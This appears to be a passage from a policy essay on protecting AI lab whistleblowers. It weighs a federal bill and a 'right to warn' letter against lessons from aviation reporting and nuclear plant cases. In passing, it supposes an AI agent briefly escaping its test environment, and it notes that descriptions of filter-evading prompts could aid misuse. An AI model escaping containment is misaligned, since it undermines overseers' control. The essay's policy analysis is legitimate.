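LawAI still judges the bill favourably, above all because it protects some warnings about danger when no one has broken the law.

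### Who and what the bills leave out

Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps. The first is that the bills help people only after they have spoken. A court would refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who had made a protected report, but the company could still put a clause in its contracts that frightens employees out of reporting. They want an AI version of the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which would make including such a clause a violation. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that led to an $18 million penalty.

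The second gap concerns people the lab doesn't pay. Academics and outside testers often examine models without pay, and a lab that dislikes their findings can cut off their access. Researchers at third-party evaluators have a similar problem, because their employer is the evaluator, not the lab. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. The gap may soon matter to more people, because the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

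The third gap is equity. The bill promises double back pay but doesn't mention shares, and courts disagree about whether to count them. Suppose Judith earns a salary of $300,000 a year, plus 1,200 shares worth another $300,000. If she spends a year out of work, she loses $600,000. Double back pay on her salary alone would only replace that loss, while counting the shares too would bring the award to $1.2 million. Neither sum would deter a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, as in an example from Gitau and colleagues. They suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation.

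Gitau and colleagues also worry about foreign staff. Someone on an H-1B visa who loses her job normally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country, but the Labor Department has 180 days to decide her complaint before she can go to court. They propose letting her stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her case continues.

Finally, they want the law to protect people who go public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. This protection resembles European law and would bring the bill much closer to the letter, but it would also attract most of the objections.

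### Would it expose dangerous secrets?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued against the letter in a series of posts on X soon after it appeared. He thought some protection for whistleblowers was sensible, but said the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", and that confidential information from a leading lab could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He would have preferred a right to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material.

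Achiam's narrower right would not let Judith tell anyone outside the lab about day four. But he found a real problem with the third principle, which Saunders reads as restricting only information that would help a competitor. A description of prompts that get past a lab's filters might have no commercial value but be very useful to a terrorist. The letter's request not to reveal information unnecessarily is a weak safeguard against that. A better rule would restrict anything that could help someone misuse or steal a model, whether or not a competitor would want it.

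Grassley's bill avoids most of this risk by protecting only reports made to employers and public officials. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the bill to California's law partly because it covers more people and disclosures while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. An employee could still send secrets to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, who could reveal them in a debate without being sued. Congress could reduce this risk by naming one office with secure systems and technical staff to receive the most sensitive material.

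### False alarms and vague rules

Employees see only part of what their company knows, so some warnings will be wrong. A false alarm costs fairly little if the warning is confidential. If lab employees sent a federal office 200 warnings a year and each warning cost $20,000 to check, the office would spend $4 million. If ten of those warnings revealed serious problems, the office would have spent $400,000 for each serious problem it found.

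If all 200 went to newspapers instead, readers would learn that 19 out of 20 warnings were mistaken, and might ignore the next one. The company might also lose customers over a problem that never existed. These are good reasons to make employees try a confidential route first, as the letter does if an adequate one exists.

That creates a problem, because someone has to decide when the confidential route has failed. Suppose Judith's lab tells her on day 29 that the director had reassuring evidence from an earlier model, but won't show it to her. The lab would say the process worked, and Judith might think the lab had brushed her off. Saunders acknowledges that the principles would need more precise rules. The independent organisation in the second principle could solve much of this problem by examining the evidence and telling her whether the lab's answer was reasonable.

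### Could employees misuse it?

An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could raise a safety concern first and then call the dismissal retaliation. Under the bill's burden of proof, a company with good records could defeat such a claim, but it would still have to pay its legal costs.

The risk grows if Congress also follows Gitau and colleagues' suggestion to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. California already has a similar presumption, which companies can rebut. But safety researchers raise concerns as part of their job. If a researcher made a protected report every quarter, almost any discipline she received would fall within 90 days of one and be presumed retaliatory. Congress could limit the presumption to formal reports, but that would leave out people who raise a problem in a meeting.

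Past cases suggest that employees seldom win easily. The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also start at the Labor Department. Employees won 3.6% of the cases decided by its investigators and 6.5% of those that went on to its judges. Those figures leave out settlements and don't show how many of the losing claims were weak. Gitau and colleagues note that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many on the technical ground that the employee worked for a subsidiary instead of the listed company itself. A lab therefore has more to fear from legal costs and embarrassment than from the chance of losing a case.

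### Would managers stop trusting safety staff?

Achiam also warned that the letter would damage trust inside the labs. He expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might later feel obliged to attack a launch in public.

This may be the hardest objection to answer, because a manager can exclude someone without breaking any rule, and a right to warn would do little for employees who no longer knew of anything to report. If Judith's director had sent his message to five people instead of 50, she might never have seen it.

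The objection applies mainly to public warnings. Managers already know that employees can go to a regulator, and banks and drug companies still hold internal meetings. Secrecy also hurts the lab, because safety staff can't fix problems they don't hear about. And labs can damage trust even without a right to warn. The three people OpenAI fired in 2026 say their firings did so.

SB 53 could provide some evidence about Achiam's concern, since it gave safety staff in California new rights in January 2026. The concern would look stronger if labs responded by sharing less with those employees than with other technical staff. No one appears to have measured whether they did.

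### What pilots report, and to whom

Aviation offers a partial test of the letter's second principle. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines.

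The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots did not trust it, because the agency that received their reports could also punish them. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power over pilots' licences, and it removes names before sharing anything. The FAA also agreed to waive penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

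NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received about two million in total. It says it has never revealed who sent one. The change from the FAA to NASA is good evidence that people report more willingly to an expert body that can't punish them.

The number of lives the reports have saved is harder to estimate. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. But better engines, cockpit warning systems and training also contributed, and other countries run their own reporting systems.

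Collecting information doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found in existing data 15,214 occasions over about three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come too close there. In 85 of them, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

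Pilots mostly report their own mistakes and near misses, while Judith wants to report her boss's decision. A reporting system like theirs would suit an engineer whose AI agent briefly escaped its test environment because she got a setting wrong. It would probably attract fewer reports that a director had deliberately cut a test short.

Congress evidently thought confidential reports were not enough, because in 2000 it gave airline workers the protection from retaliation that Grassley's bill borrows. The law did not clearly cover people who designed and built aircraft until Congress extended it in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. That supports the argument for covering outside evaluators before an AI disaster.

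### Legal protection at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a better test of Grassley's approach. Congress has protected nuclear workers from retaliation since 1978, and Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the AI bill in the same tradition.

In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, learned that the plant was moving too much hot fuel into a storage pool at once. He pressed the issue inside the company for about two years before going to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Time magazine reported in 1996 that the commission had known about the practice for years and tolerated it. All three reactors were shut down by that spring. The commission ordered the company to bring in an outside organisation to oversee how it handled employees' concerns, and fined it $2.1 million in 1997.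 Only two of the reactors restarted, one in 1998 and the other in 1999.

The law had been in force for 14 years when Galatis found the problem, and it did not make his company or the commission listen. But once the commission took the matter seriously, it could keep the reactors closed until the company changed. The closure cost far more than the fine or any payment to a whistleblower.

Workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had the same legal protection. In 2002 they found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick. The commission proposed fining the company $5.45 million. Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer there, said the company had fired him for pressing it to clean and inspect the lid. A jury later convicted him of helping to mislead the regulator about the lid's condition. His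 case shows how hard it can be to tell a whistleblower from a participant in the wrongdoing, even with an expert regulator and a criminal trial.

The nuclear commission had inspectors at every plant and could shut one down. Congress has not yet created a regulator like it for AI. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills, two of them new in December 2026, that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. For Judith, such a regulator might matter as much as protection from retaliation, because it could order the lab to run the last six days of the test.
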